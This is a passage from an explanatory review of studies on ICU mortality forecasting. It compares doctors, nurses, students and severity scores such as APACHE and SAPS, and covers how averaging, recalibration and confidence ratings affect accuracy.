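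Without such records, a gain is much harder to guarantee. Byun and Wilder show that someone unsure of an AI's accuracy can still be certain to benefit if the AI has a known minimum level of skill and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, guaranteeing a benefit requires the AI to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, in proportion to the correlation. They also compared people with large language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

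### Daily forecasts in intensive care

SUPPORT used a single estimate from the third day, but ICU doctors revise their opinions every day. In *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models*, Minne and colleagues (2013) tested whether a formula could use those revisions. On each of days 2 to 7 of an ICU stay, their models forecast whether the patient would die in hospital. The simplest version used the SAPS II score at admission and patterns in the patient's SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) scores, which rate how badly each organ system is failing. A second version added the average SOFA score, the highest score and the change over time. The third added the same three summaries of the doctors' forecasts of death.

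| Forecast | AUC, days 2 to 7 | Brier score, days 2 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.78–0.79 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Models without the doctors' forecasts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Models with the doctors' forecasts | 0.80–0.83 | 0.13–0.16 |

The doctors ranked patients clearly better than the models that left out their forecasts, but had about the same Brier scores, so the doctors' forecasts were probably less well calibrated. Logistic regression corrects calibration when it combines the doctors' and model's estimates. This could explain some of the improvement in the Brier score, but recalibration alone could not have raised the AUC.

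Some of the higher AUC may have come from averaging the doctors' forecasts over several days, as the third version did, because an average is often steadier than the latest forecast. The study therefore doesn't show exactly how much the organ-failure scores added to the doctors' opinions. Minne and colleagues also called for tests at other hospitals before anyone relied on the combined model.

Marcin (2000), *Combining physician's subjective and physiology-based objective mortality risk predictions*, found a smaller gain in 642 children in intensive care. Doctors and nurses gave an exact risk of death and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. A Bayesian formula combined their estimates with those of PRISM III, a children's severity score, giving more weight to more certain estimates. PRISM III alone had an AUC of 0.924, and the four staff groups had AUCs from 0.870 to 0.953. The combined AUCs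 were higher than those of PRISM III or the staff alone, but the evidence for improvement over the staff was weaker, with p-values of up to 0.09. The best staff group already ranked 95% of pairs correctly, which left little room for improvement. Calibration also improved.

A simpler method is to sort patients by both forecasts. Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, studied 961 patients on ventilators at five European ICUs. The staff ranked patients at least as well as the statistical models did, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for models that used all the objective measurements. But the staff were too pessimistic about the sickest patients. When they estimated a 0 to 60% chance of survival, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher.

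Boeck and colleagues divided the patients into three groups by the staff's estimates and then divided each group into three by SAPS II. In every staff group, patients with a low SAPS II risk survived significantly more often than those with a high risk. The score therefore added useful information to the staff's estimates, even for patients the staff considered very likely to die. A doctor who overrides the score in such cases discards that information. Boeck and colleagues advise treating a disagreement between the staff and the score as a sign of uncertainty.

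### Combining compared with overriding

For the patient with a model estimate of 30% and a doctor's estimate of 60%, an override would use 60%, whereas the formula gives 44%. The SUPPORT doctors made their estimates independently of the model, and nobody had to choose between the two for a particular patient.

A doctor could try to combine the model's estimate with her own in her head, but she would need to know how much evidence the two estimates share. Suppose half the patients on a ward die, and the doctor and the model both give one patient a 70% risk of death based on the same blood results. The right combined estimate is still 70%. If the doctor treats the model as an independent second opinion, she counts the blood results twice, multiplying the two odds of 2.33 together and arriving at 84%.

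Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the consequences of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. They define the marginal value of an AI's advice as how much it would reduce an ideal decision-maker's expected loss when added to what the person already knows. They then subtract the person's mistakes in using the advice. When the overlap in evidence is small, the advice helps people even if they double-count. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a much better AI improves them. With a large overlap, it is best to let either the person or the AI decide alone. These results come from mathematics rather than from observing doctors. Showing how common the mistake is requires experiments in which people see a model's output.

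A fixed formula gives the doctor's estimate the same weight whether she has a decisive new fact or a vague impression. Suppose the model says 30% and the doctor says 98% because a scan taken an hour ago shows a catastrophic brain haemorrhage. With weights of one half, the formula gives 82%, which is closer to her estimate than the plain average of 64% but still too low if she has read the scan correctly. This is a broken-leg case, so she should override the formula. Marcin's certainty ratings are one way to give such facts more weight without an override, provided that doctors are more accurate when they feel more certain.

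### The trial that gave doctors the estimates

The second phase of SUPPORT tested in a controlled trial whether better information would improve care near the end of life. The first phase had found serious problems. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders came within two days of death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least 10 days in intensive care.

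*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports results for 4,804 patients, 2,652 in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. The researchers randomised doctors by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of the patient's chance of surviving to each day for the next six months, the likely outcome of CPR, and disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also talked with the patient, the family and the staff about the prognosis, the patient's wishes and pain control.

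None of the five targeted outcomes improved significantly. A ratio of 1 in the table means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes not to have CPR | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
| Days in an ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
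| Level of reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

The interval for doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes leaves room for a real improvement, but the other intervals rule out large benefits. The result for days in intensive care is especially informative, since a reduction of more than about 13% is unlikely. Fifteen years later GeriPal (2010), a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, slightly overstated these findings when it wrote that the $29 million project had "absolutely no impact" on the quality of end-of-life care.

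The trial did not test whether the estimates improved doctors' predictions, because none of its five outcomes measured how accurate those predictions were. It also tested the estimates and the nurses' work together. Since the combination had so little effect, the estimates alone probably did not change care much either, unless the nurses' work cancelled their effect.

### Why care did not change

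Poor delivery of the estimates is probably not the explanation. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that the prognostic reports reached the medical team on time on day 3 in 83% of cases. Other parts of the programme worked less well. Patients' accounts of their wishes were unavailable in 56% of cases in the first week, and nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient but only 3.5 with that patient's doctors. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless judged that the hospitals carried out the intervention "vigorously and completely".

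Critics proposed many other reasons for the failure. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted them into 11 categories and examined the first ten. Some critics thought that doctors had ignored the nurses too easily or that the intervention had been too polite. Others blamed the way it presented information, its neglect of primary care doctors or its late start in each patient's illness. Still others argued that usual care had not been seriously flawed. Lynn and colleagues found some of these concerns important but concluded that none explained the failure. Several of them had worked on SUPPORT, so they were not disinterested. They also rejected the explanations one at a time, so several together could still account for the result.

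The eleventh explanation was that the trial had the wrong target because it assumed that care would improve if individual patients and doctors made better-informed decisions. Zhong and Lynn argue that habit and the way hospitals are organised have more influence than those decisions. They cite a SUPPORT analysis in which where patients died was closely related to the number of hospital beds available locally. If a region's supply of beds largely determines whether people die in hospital, a more accurate survival estimate will do little to change where they die.

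The accuracy results suggest a further reason. Doctors already ranked patients as well as the model did, so much of the information in the reports would not have been new to them. When a report differed from a doctor's opinion, she had to decide how much to trust it. Thibault (1997), in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients*, gives reasons for caution. Models are least reliable for patients at very high risk, because there are few past cases to learn from, and these are the patients for whom a doctor might consider stopping treatment. The developers of APACHE III also kept its equation secret, which made its predictions harder for doctors and families to believe.

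A better forecast may also leave the right decision unchanged. If a doctor would continue full treatment whether a patient's chance of surviving six months was 40% or 55%, correcting the doctor's estimate from one to the other improves the Brier score on average but does not change the patient's care.

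## Students, nurses, trainees and senior doctors as forecasters

The formula that combines a doctor's forecast with a model's can also combine the forecasts of two doctors. Hospitals could use it this way when junior doctors have to judge very sick patients with no senior doctor present. Poses, Bekes and colleagues (1990), in *Are Two (Inexperienced) Heads Better Than One (Experienced) Head?*, tested whether two juniors could replace one senior.

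### Two junior doctors and one senior

Within 24 hours of each of 269 consecutive ICU admissions, three doctors separately estimated the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive. They were the patient's intern or resident (a recent graduate still in training), a fellow (a more experienced doctor specialising in intensive care) and the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge).

| Forecaster | Brier score | AUC |
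|---|---|---|
| Intern or resident | 0.126 | 0.83 |
| Fellow | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| Attending physician | 0.119 | 0.86 |
| Average of the resident's and fellow's estimates | 0.117 | 0.85 |

The attending physicians had a significantly better Brier score than either junior group. The plain average of the two junior estimates did slightly better still, and that difference was also significant. The AUCs are too close to separate the groups, since each has a standard error of 0.03.

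How much an average gains depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. If two doctors give a patient probabilities a and b, and the outcome y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, then

squared error of the average = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − ¼(a − b)².

Suppose the two doctors estimate the risk of death at 60% and 90% for a patient who dies. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625. The last term of the formula is never negative, so averaging can't give a worse Brier score than the mean of the two doctors' scores, though it can give a worse score than the better doctor's.

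The same formula gives the size of the juniors' disagreements. The residents' and fellows' Brier scores averaged 0.1265, and their averaged forecasts scored 0.117, so a quarter of the mean squared difference between their forecasts was about 0.0095. They therefore typically differed by about 20 percentage points on the same patient. Individually, they scored about 0.0075 worse on average than the attending physicians. If they had been no more accurate individually and had typically differed by less than about 17 points, their averaged forecasts would also have scored worse than the attending physicians'.

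Poses and colleagues suggest that averaging helped because it tempers extreme estimates and draws on complementary abilities. A logistic regression supports the second explanation, since the residents' and fellows' estimates each added information to the other's. But the average ranked patients no better than the fellows did alone, so tempering extremes probably accounted for much of the gain. A formula that pulled every junior's estimate towards the middle might have achieved part of that gain without a second doctor.

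In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, Winkler and Poses (1993) compared forecasts from four types of doctor, along with averages of two, three and four forecasts. Performance improved on average as they added forecasts, yet the best combination used only two, from the two types of doctor who did best individually. The most experienced doctors did better overall, mainly because they ranked patients' chances of survival more accurately. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated, a more favourable finding for junior doctors than the 1990 result.

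An equal-weight average loses accuracy when one forecaster is much weaker than the rest. If two forecasters make independent errors, averaging them improves on the first alone only if the second's error variance is less than three times the first's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. Weights fitted to past patients would reduce the problem by giving the weaker forecaster less influence.

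### Noise and shared bias

Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case, between people or within one person over time. It differs from bias, which is error that tends in one direction. Medical researchers have long studied noise under other names. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025) equates it with poor inter-rater reliability (different people disagree) and poor intra-rater reliability (one person is inconsistent).

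*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* divides noise into three kinds. To illustrate them, suppose three doctors each estimate that the man with pneumonia has a 60% risk of death, when most of their colleagues would say 40%.

- **Level noise:** the first doctor gives nearly all her patients higher risks than her colleagues do.
- **Stable pattern noise:** the second is no gloomier than anyone else overall, but he always gives unusual weight to age in patients with pneumonia.
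- **Occasion noise:** the third is at the end of a night shift and would have said 45% after some sleep.

The article describes a pilot study in which 20 ICU clinicians estimated the probability of death for the same set of patients. Their estimates for each patient varied, and some clinicians gave higher estimates on average than others. The researchers also repeated the third case as case 51 without telling them, and clinicians contradicted their own earlier answers. This shows that occasion noise exists, but one repeated case is too little to measure it well.

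Senior staff do not clearly agree with each other more than other staff do. In *The ICUPASS Study* (2026), 84 ICU professionals in the West Midlands of England read the same 10 invented cases and rated, on a 10-point scale, how likely they would be to admit each patient. The middle half of the ratings spanned six points. Consultants and senior registrars, who make these decisions, gave ratings similar to those of other staff. Some of the six-point spread comes from real differences between the 10 patients rather than noise, and admission decisions depend on values as well as forecasts.

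Averaging several clinicians' estimates reduces all three kinds of noise. If their errors are independent, the typical size of the noise falls with the square root of the number of clinicians, so averaging four estimates halves it. Averaging one clinician's repeated estimates reduces only occasion noise, because she brings the same habits to each one. According to the article, repeating the estimate helps only if she approaches the case from a different angle or with different information.

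Averaging forecasts does not remove a bias that all the forecasters share. The 20-point overestimate of death that Boeck and colleagues found in high-risk patients was similar among nurses, junior doctors and attending physicians, across hospitals, and in both medical and surgical patients. If each forecaster is 20 points too high on average, with random scatter of another 20 points, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 28 points for one person, 22 for the average of four and 20 for the average of a thousand. A second opinion therefore does little to reduce such an error, but recalibration against past outcomes could remove most of it.

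Noise in doctors' estimates also causes overrides that don't reflect any real difference in the patient's risk. Suppose a score correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk, and doctors' estimates for them follow a bell curve centered on 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If doctors override the score whenever they differ from it by more than 20 points, they will do so for 18% of these patients, and their estimate will be worse every time. Comparing the score with the average of two independent estimates instead would reduce the share of overrides to 6%, and averaging three would reduce it to 2%.

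### Forecasts in the first three hours

Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, compared predictions from a wider range of people. At a Dutch teaching hospital, a medical or nursing student, a nurse and a doctor each predicted, within three hours of a patient's emergency admission to intensive care, whether the patient would survive the hospital stay. The students had completed at least a year of their course, had learned to carry out a structured physical examination, and took no part in the patients' care.

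Of the 827 patients, 178 (22%) died in hospital. All three groups were too optimistic. Students forecast death for 11% of patients, nurses for 15% and doctors for 17%.

| Forecaster | Patients rated | Deaths forecast correctly | Survivors wrongly forecast to die | AUC of the yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 827 | 28% | 6% | 0.61 |
| Nurses | 709 | 34% | 10% | 0.62 |
| Doctors | 507 | 45% | 9% | 0.68 |

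Cox and colleagues did not publish the two middle columns of percentages, but these can be calculated from their other figures. The AUC of a yes-or-no forecast determines the difference between the two percentages, and the share of patients forecast to die then determines the percentages themselves. The calculation assumes that the patients rated by nurses and doctors had the same 22% death rate as the whole group. The resulting odds ratios are 5.9, 4.7 and 8.1, close to the published 5.8, 4.7 and 7.7.

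The groups did not differ significantly in the proportion of correct forecasts. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* overstates this result by citing the study as finding that experienced physicians were not significantly more accurate than medical students. Cox and colleagues recorded nothing about the doctors' experience. The proportion correct is also an insensitive measure here. It was about 80% for students, 78% for nurses and 81% for doctors, and forecasting survival for every patient would have been right for 78%. The doctors identified 45% of the deaths and the students 28%. Judging by the published confidence intervals, chance would produce an AUC gap as large as the one between doctors and students only about 2% of the time.

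The comparison has other weaknesses. The groups rated different subsets of patients, because nurses and doctors were sometimes absent or busy. Patients with and without a doctor's forecast were about equally ill, so this may not have distorted the results much. The students were supposed to answer first, but Cox and colleagues could not fully prevent them from learning what the doctors and nurses thought, which may have made the students look better at forecasting than they were.

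In the 481 cases with all three forecasts, counting the votes for death gave an AUC of 0.70, and the odds of death rose by a factor of 2.4 with each extra vote. For survival to six months, the count had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for each group of forecasters alone. Part of this gain comes from the finer scale, because a yes-or-no forecast sorts patients into two groups, while a count from zero to three sorts them into four and leaves fewer ties. One doctor giving a percentage might have ranked patients better than three people voting.

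### Testing the comparison with APACHE IV

The 2025 article took its AUCs, 0.83 for APACHE IV and 0.68 for the doctors, from a reanalysis of these Dutch data. It attributes the advantage of such scores to their lack of noise, but APACHE IV has many possible values, while the doctors could give only one of two answers.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, sets out the proof that a yes-or-no forecast has an AUC equal to the mean of its sensitivity (the share of deaths it identifies) and its specificity (the share of survivors it identifies). Take one patient who died and one who survived. The forecast ranks them correctly if it says "die" for the first and "live" for the second, which happens with probability sensitivity × specificity. If it gives both patients the same answer, they are tied, and the usual convention counts a tie as half right. Adding half the probability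 of a tie gives

AUC = sens × spec + ½[sens × (1 − spec) + (1 − sens) × spec] = ½(sens + spec).

The Dutch doctors gave the same answer for both patients in more than half of the pairs. Each of these ties earned half a point, however well the doctors could have told the two patients apart. The scoring of ties can change the AUC considerably. Muschelli got an AUC of 0.604 from one command in a statistics program and 0.364 on the same data from another, which gave ties no credit.

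Muschelli proposes converting the continuous score to a yes-or-no forecast as well, then comparing sensitivity and specificity. If APACHE IV had forecast death for 17% of patients, as the doctors did, its sensitivity and specificity could be estimated from its AUC of 0.83. Assuming its values follow bell curves of equal spread among those who died and those who survived, it would identify about 49% of the deaths and wrongly forecast death for 8% of the survivors. Its yes-or-no AUC would be 0.70, compared with the doctors' 0.68.

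The comparison can also be made in the other direction, by estimating a full AUC from each group's odds ratio. Fill's formula gives 0.80 for the doctors (odds ratio 7.7), 0.77 for the students (5.8) and 0.74 for the nurses (4.7). The doctors' confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.85, which includes the score's 0.83. Both calculations rest on assumptions about forecasts that nobody collected, but in both, most of the score's apparent lead of 0.15 comes from the form of the question.

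APACHE IV had a second advantage, which was later information. *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006) describes a score built on information from the first day in intensive care, whereas the Dutch staff saw their patients a median of 1.8 hours after admission. The score could therefore include a collapse in blood pressure ten hours later, which the doctor could not have seen. This may have mattered less than it seems, since the large Australian study of APACHE II found that admission values ranked patients about as well as the worst values of the first 24 hours. The Dutch data are therefore compatible with a small lead for the score, but they give little reason to think that a doctor's forecast is far worse than APACHE IV's, or that a doctor should never override the score.

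### What seniority adds

Among studies that compared junior and senior doctors directly, *Can the experienced ICU physician predict ICU length of stay and outcome* (Gusmão Vicente and colleagues, 2004) provides the clearest result in favour of experience. The researchers interviewed doctors about 223 patients in the first 12 hours of intensive care and measured agreement between forecast and outcome with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.43 for doctors with less than a year of ICU experience, 0.52 for fellows and 0.68 for supervising doctors.

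If one patient in five dies and each group forecasts death for one in five, chance alone would make 68% of forecasts correct. A kappa of 0.43 would then correspond to 82% correct, 0.52 to 85% and 0.68 to 90%, so the seniors would make slightly more than half as many errors as the juniors. Gusmão Vicente and colleagues conclude that experienced doctors were better at predicting outcomes, but according to a later Brazilian study, the difference was not statistically significant.

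That later study, *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* (Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from seniority. Residents, fellows and senior doctors rated the same 118 patients within 48 hours of admission, choosing a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, without seeing one another's answers. All three groups were well calibrated. With only 45 deaths, each AUC could be wrong by about 0.08 in either direction, and only five people made the senior forecasts.

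| Study | Measure | Junior doctors | Fellows | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses and colleagues | AUC | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gusmão Vicente and colleagues | Kappa | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Carneiro and colleagues | AUC | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Boeck and colleagues | AUC | 0.78 | – | 0.75 |

Seniority also made no difference to the accuracy of doctors' predictions in Ramos, Dias and Forte (2018), *Physicians’ ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients*, which covered 2,374 referrals to intensive care in Brazil. The doctors correctly predicted 31% of the deaths and 91% of the survivals, with an AUC of 0.61. Carneiro and colleagues note that in Kruse's 1988 study, interns, residents and fellows ranked patients by risk equally well.

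In the three studies in the table that asked for probabilities, seniors' scores for ranking patients were between 0.03 lower and 0.03 higher than juniors'. The large gap is in kappa, which depends both on how well a doctor ranks patients and on where the doctor draws the line between "will live" and "will die". Perhaps experience mainly teaches doctors where to draw that line. The juniors' poorer calibration in 1990 fits this explanation, but the seniors in Boeck's study overestimated mortality as much as everyone else.

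Discussion with senior doctors may also narrow the gap. A resident who gives an estimate a day or two after admission has probably heard the senior doctor's view of the patient, which can influence even a private estimate. If so, some of the juniors' accuracy in these studies comes from their seniors, and they would do worse alone at night. The Dutch students and doctors gave their estimates much sooner after admission, with less time for discussion, and the more qualified group did better.

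Medical training helps at the start. Carneiro and colleagues also questioned the relative or other person making decisions for each patient, and their AUC was 0.63, far below the 0.82 of residents with a median age of 26. Relatives scored 0.69 when asked about the chance of survival but 0.56, little better than guessing, when asked about the chance of death, while the wording made no such difference to doctors. Relatives have reasons for hope that no doctor shares, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap.

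Experience may matter as much as profession in how well nurses predict death. Brabrand, Hallas and Knudsen (2014), in *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, studied 2,848 admissions to a Danish unit for newly arrived medical patients, most of them much less ill than ICU patients. Predictions by nursing staff with under five years of experience had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for those with five to nine years and nearly 0.9 for those with more than ten. Only 3% of patients died, so each experience group saw fewer than 20 deaths and the confidence intervals overlap. The nursing staff as a whole reached 0.82 and the doctors 0.76, but the nurses had a median of 7.4 years of experience and the doctors 3.8.

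In intensive care, nurses usually rank patients by risk about as well as doctors or slightly worse. Boeck and colleagues report an AUC of 0.74 for nurses and 0.75 for attending physicians. In *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*, Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022) studied 162 surgical patients and found AUCs of 0.85 for nurses and 0.90 for doctors when forecasting death in the ICU. Chance could explain that difference.

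Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, found a much larger gap between doctors and nurses. Doctors in Shanghai got about 90.1% of their yes-or-no forecasts right, and nurses got about 64.4% right. Unless more than a third of the patients died, the nurses would have done better by forecasting survival for everyone. They may have forecast far too many deaths, which would lower their accuracy even if they could tell which patients were sicker.

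Experience may add so little partly because it is hard to learn forecasting in intensive care. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* lists what people need to develop reliable intuition: clear and prompt feedback, stable links between signs and outcomes, and enough opportunity to learn them. ICU patients vary so much that these conditions may often not be met. A doctor can forecast for 20 years without learning much from it if nobody compares her forecasts with what happened.

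### When several juniors can replace one senior

The remaining advantage of seniority is often small enough that averaging several juniors' estimates can make up for it. The number of juniors needed depends on how much less accurate each one is than the senior and how often they make the same mistakes. If n juniors have equal error variance and their errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as one senior's estimate when each junior's error variance is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times the senior's. Error is the difference between an estimate and the patient's true risk, and the formula assumes that nobody's estimates are biased.

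| Juniors averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

If juniors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of three juniors' estimates can match a senior's accuracy as long as each junior has no more than 1.5 times her error variance. If each has more than twice her error variance, no number of juniors is enough. With a correlation of 0.75, going from two juniors to five barely improves the average. If conferring raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.75, a hospital would gain more from collecting two estimates before the doctors confer than from polling the whole team after a ward round.

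Averaging also works only if the forecasters have some skill. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), nine specialists in newborn care forecast which very small babies would fail to grow properly. Their AUC was 0.51 and their agreement with one another was low (kappa 0.22). More and less experienced specialists did not differ significantly. Because the forecasts contained almost no information, averaging them would not have produced a useful forecast, even though averaging usually helps more when forecasters disagree.

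A group of juniors also cannot replace a senior who knows something they do not. If she recognises a rare complication that all three juniors have missed, their average will be wrong but will look reliable because they agree. Her knowledge is then private information, like the broken leg, and a reason to follow her rather than the average.

Leaving out an available senior doctor's estimate wastes information, even in routine cases. In the 1990 study, averaging the attending physician's and fellow's estimates would have given a Brier score of about 0.114 if those two had disagreed as much as the resident and the fellow did. That would have been better than the attending's score alone (0.119) or the score from averaging the resident's and fellow's estimates (0.117).

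## Confidence and agreement as signs of a reliable judgment

Giving more weight to confident forecasts, as Marcin's formula did, helps only if those forecasts are right more often. A colleague's agreement could also be a sign that a forecast is reliable. If either confidence or agreement predicts accuracy, reviewers could override a score when they are sure, or when two of them agree, and otherwise keep it.

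Detsky and colleagues (2017) tested both signs in five ICUs at three Philadelphia hospitals. They enrolled 303 patients on their third to sixth day in intensive care who had needed a ventilator for more than 48 hours, drugs to support their circulation for more than 24 hours, or both. They left out patients with shorter stays, whose outcomes are often easy to predict. Each patient's senior doctor and bedside nurse predicted whether the patient would survive the hospital stay and whether, six months later, the patient would be alive, be back home, use the toilet alone, climb ten stairs alone, and think and remember clearly. The doctors and nurses answered yes or no to each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Detsky and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as confident.

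### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much a forecast should change the odds of an outcome, and a ratio of 1 means the forecast should leave them unchanged. The positive likelihood ratio, used for a forecast of death, is the share of deaths the forecaster predicted divided by the share of survivors the forecaster wrongly expected to die. The negative likelihood ratio, used for a forecast of survival, is the share of deaths the forecaster missed divided by the share of survivors the forecaster correctly expected to live.

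In Philadelphia, 128 of the patients with a doctor's forecast died within six months and 168 lived. The doctors had forecast death for 81 of those who died and 18 of those who lived. These counts follow from the published ratios, and they match the total of 99 forecasts of death in *Factors associated with physicians’ predictions of six-month mortality in critically ill patients* (2020), a further analysis of the same patients. The two ratios are

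positive: (81/128) / (18/168) = 0.633/0.107 = 5.9

negative: (47/128) / (150/168) = 0.367/0.893 = 0.41.

Dividing the first by the second gives 14.4, the diagnostic odds ratio.

Suppose the man with pneumonia has a 20% risk of dying within six months before his doctor makes a forecast. His odds of death are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If she forecasts death, the odds become 0.25 × 5.9 = 1.48, and his risk rises to 1.48/2.48, or 60%. If she forecasts survival, the odds become 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.10, and his risk falls to 9%.

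When doctors felt confident in a forecast of death, the positive likelihood ratio was 33, which would raise the man's risk from 20% to 89%. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 131, so his risk could be anywhere from 68% to 97%. His true risk is lower than calculated if the 20% came from a score that used the same blood results as the doctor, because multiplying then counts those results twice.

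### Where confidence helped

Each pair of figures in the table gives the positive ratio, then the negative ratio. The outcome is always the bad one, such as death or being unable to climb the stairs. The last column gives the doctors' AUC when they were confident and when they were not.

| Outcome | Doctors, all forecasts | Doctors, confident | Doctor and nurse agreed, both confident | Doctors' AUC, confident / not |
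|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 4.8 / 0.64 | 7.3 / 0.61 | 17.3 / 0.44 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Death within six months | 5.9 / 0.41 | 33.0 / 0.18 | 40.4 / 0.18 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
| Not back home | 3.2 / 0.49 | 5.6 / 0.28 | 15.2 / 0.14 | 0.81 / 0.62 |
| Cannot use the toilet alone | 6.0 / 0.51 | 22.9 / 0.30 | 15.8 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.58 |
| Cannot climb ten stairs | 2.2 / 0.51 | 3.8 / 0.35 | 5.4 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.59 |
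| Impaired thinking or memory | 2.4 / 0.75 | 4.5 / 0.74 | 12.4 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.58 |

Confidence was most useful as a sign of accuracy when doctors forecast whether patients would be alive at six months. The doctors felt confident about 120 patients, or 41%. They forecast death for 35 of these, and 33 died. They forecast survival for the other 85, and 78 lived. Overall, 93% of their confident forecasts were correct, compared with about 68% of the rest. Subtracting the confident forecasts from the total gives likelihood ratios for death of roughly 3 when unsure doctors forecast death and 0.56 when they forecast survival.

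The nurses' forecasts showed a similar but weaker pattern. For death within six months, the nurses' ratios were 4.2 and 0.56 overall, and 9.9 and 0.42 when they were confident. Doctors ranked patients significantly better than nurses did only for survival to six months.

For death in hospital, the outcome that severity scores usually forecast, confidence made little difference. Confident doctors forecast a hospital death for 16 patients, and only eight of them died there, so a doctor who added an alarm because of such a forecast would have been right half the time. The positive likelihood ratio was 7.3, but only 12% of the patients in this group died in hospital, so the forecast raised the odds of death from 0.137 to 1, a risk of 50%.

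The doctors were also confident about outcomes they could not forecast well. They gave confident answers on thinking and memory for 90 of the 164 survivors they rated, a larger share than for survival, yet their AUC for those answers was 0.62. They spotted only 10 of the 32 patients in this group who turned out to be impaired. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be nearly worthless on one question even if it is a good sign on another, so a hospital would have to check each question separately.

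Later research on brain haemorrhage also found that clinicians forecast death better than recovery. In *Predictive Accuracy of Clinicians Estimates of Death and Recovery* (2025), clinicians forecast death very well, but their forecasts of a good functional recovery were right only 54% of the time, and their forecasts of a return to usual activities were right 50% of the time.

Detsky and colleagues did not assess calibration, and their yes-or-no questions would have made that hard. A doctor who is "very confident" that a patient will die may mean 80% or 99%. Both count as the same forecast, although a family deciding about treatment might respond to them very differently.

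### Confidence that comes from the person

Doctors differ in how readily they feel sure. *Factors associated with physicians’ predictions of six-month mortality in critically ill patients* found that older doctors were less confident than younger ones. Doctors were also less confident in medical ICUs and about patients with higher APACHE III scores. A confidence rating of 4 out of 5 from a cautious doctor may therefore be a better sign of a correct forecast than a 5 from a bold one. Comparing each doctor's confidence with her own past ratings and results would partly solve this problem, but it would require a long record of her forecasts.

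Relatives of intensive care patients can be much more confident than doctors without being more accurate. In *Outcome Predictions at Two Time Points among Surrogates and Physicians*, Dufour, Duehren and colleagues (2025) asked doctors and relatives about 100 patients who had spent about a week on a ventilator. The relatives' median estimate of the chance of being alive in three months was 91%, and the doctors' was 65%. Between 54 and 58 of the patients were alive then (the researchers could not trace four). Yet the relatives ranked the patients' chances almost as well as the doctors did, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.69. The relatives' near-certainty mostly reflected hope. Recalibration could correct for that, but a rule that gave more weight to confident people would have favoured the relatives over the doctors.

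Clinicians can also be overconfident. In *Are providers overconfident in predicting outcome after cardiac arrest?* (2020), 65 critical care and neurology clinicians read descriptions of 62 real patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest and made 470 assessments. Their median confidence in forecasting survival was 80, but only 66% of the forecasts were right. About 78% of the patients died, so forecasting death for everyone would have been right more often. Nine in ten errors were forecasts of survival for patients who died, though some of those patients may have died because doctors withdrew treatment.

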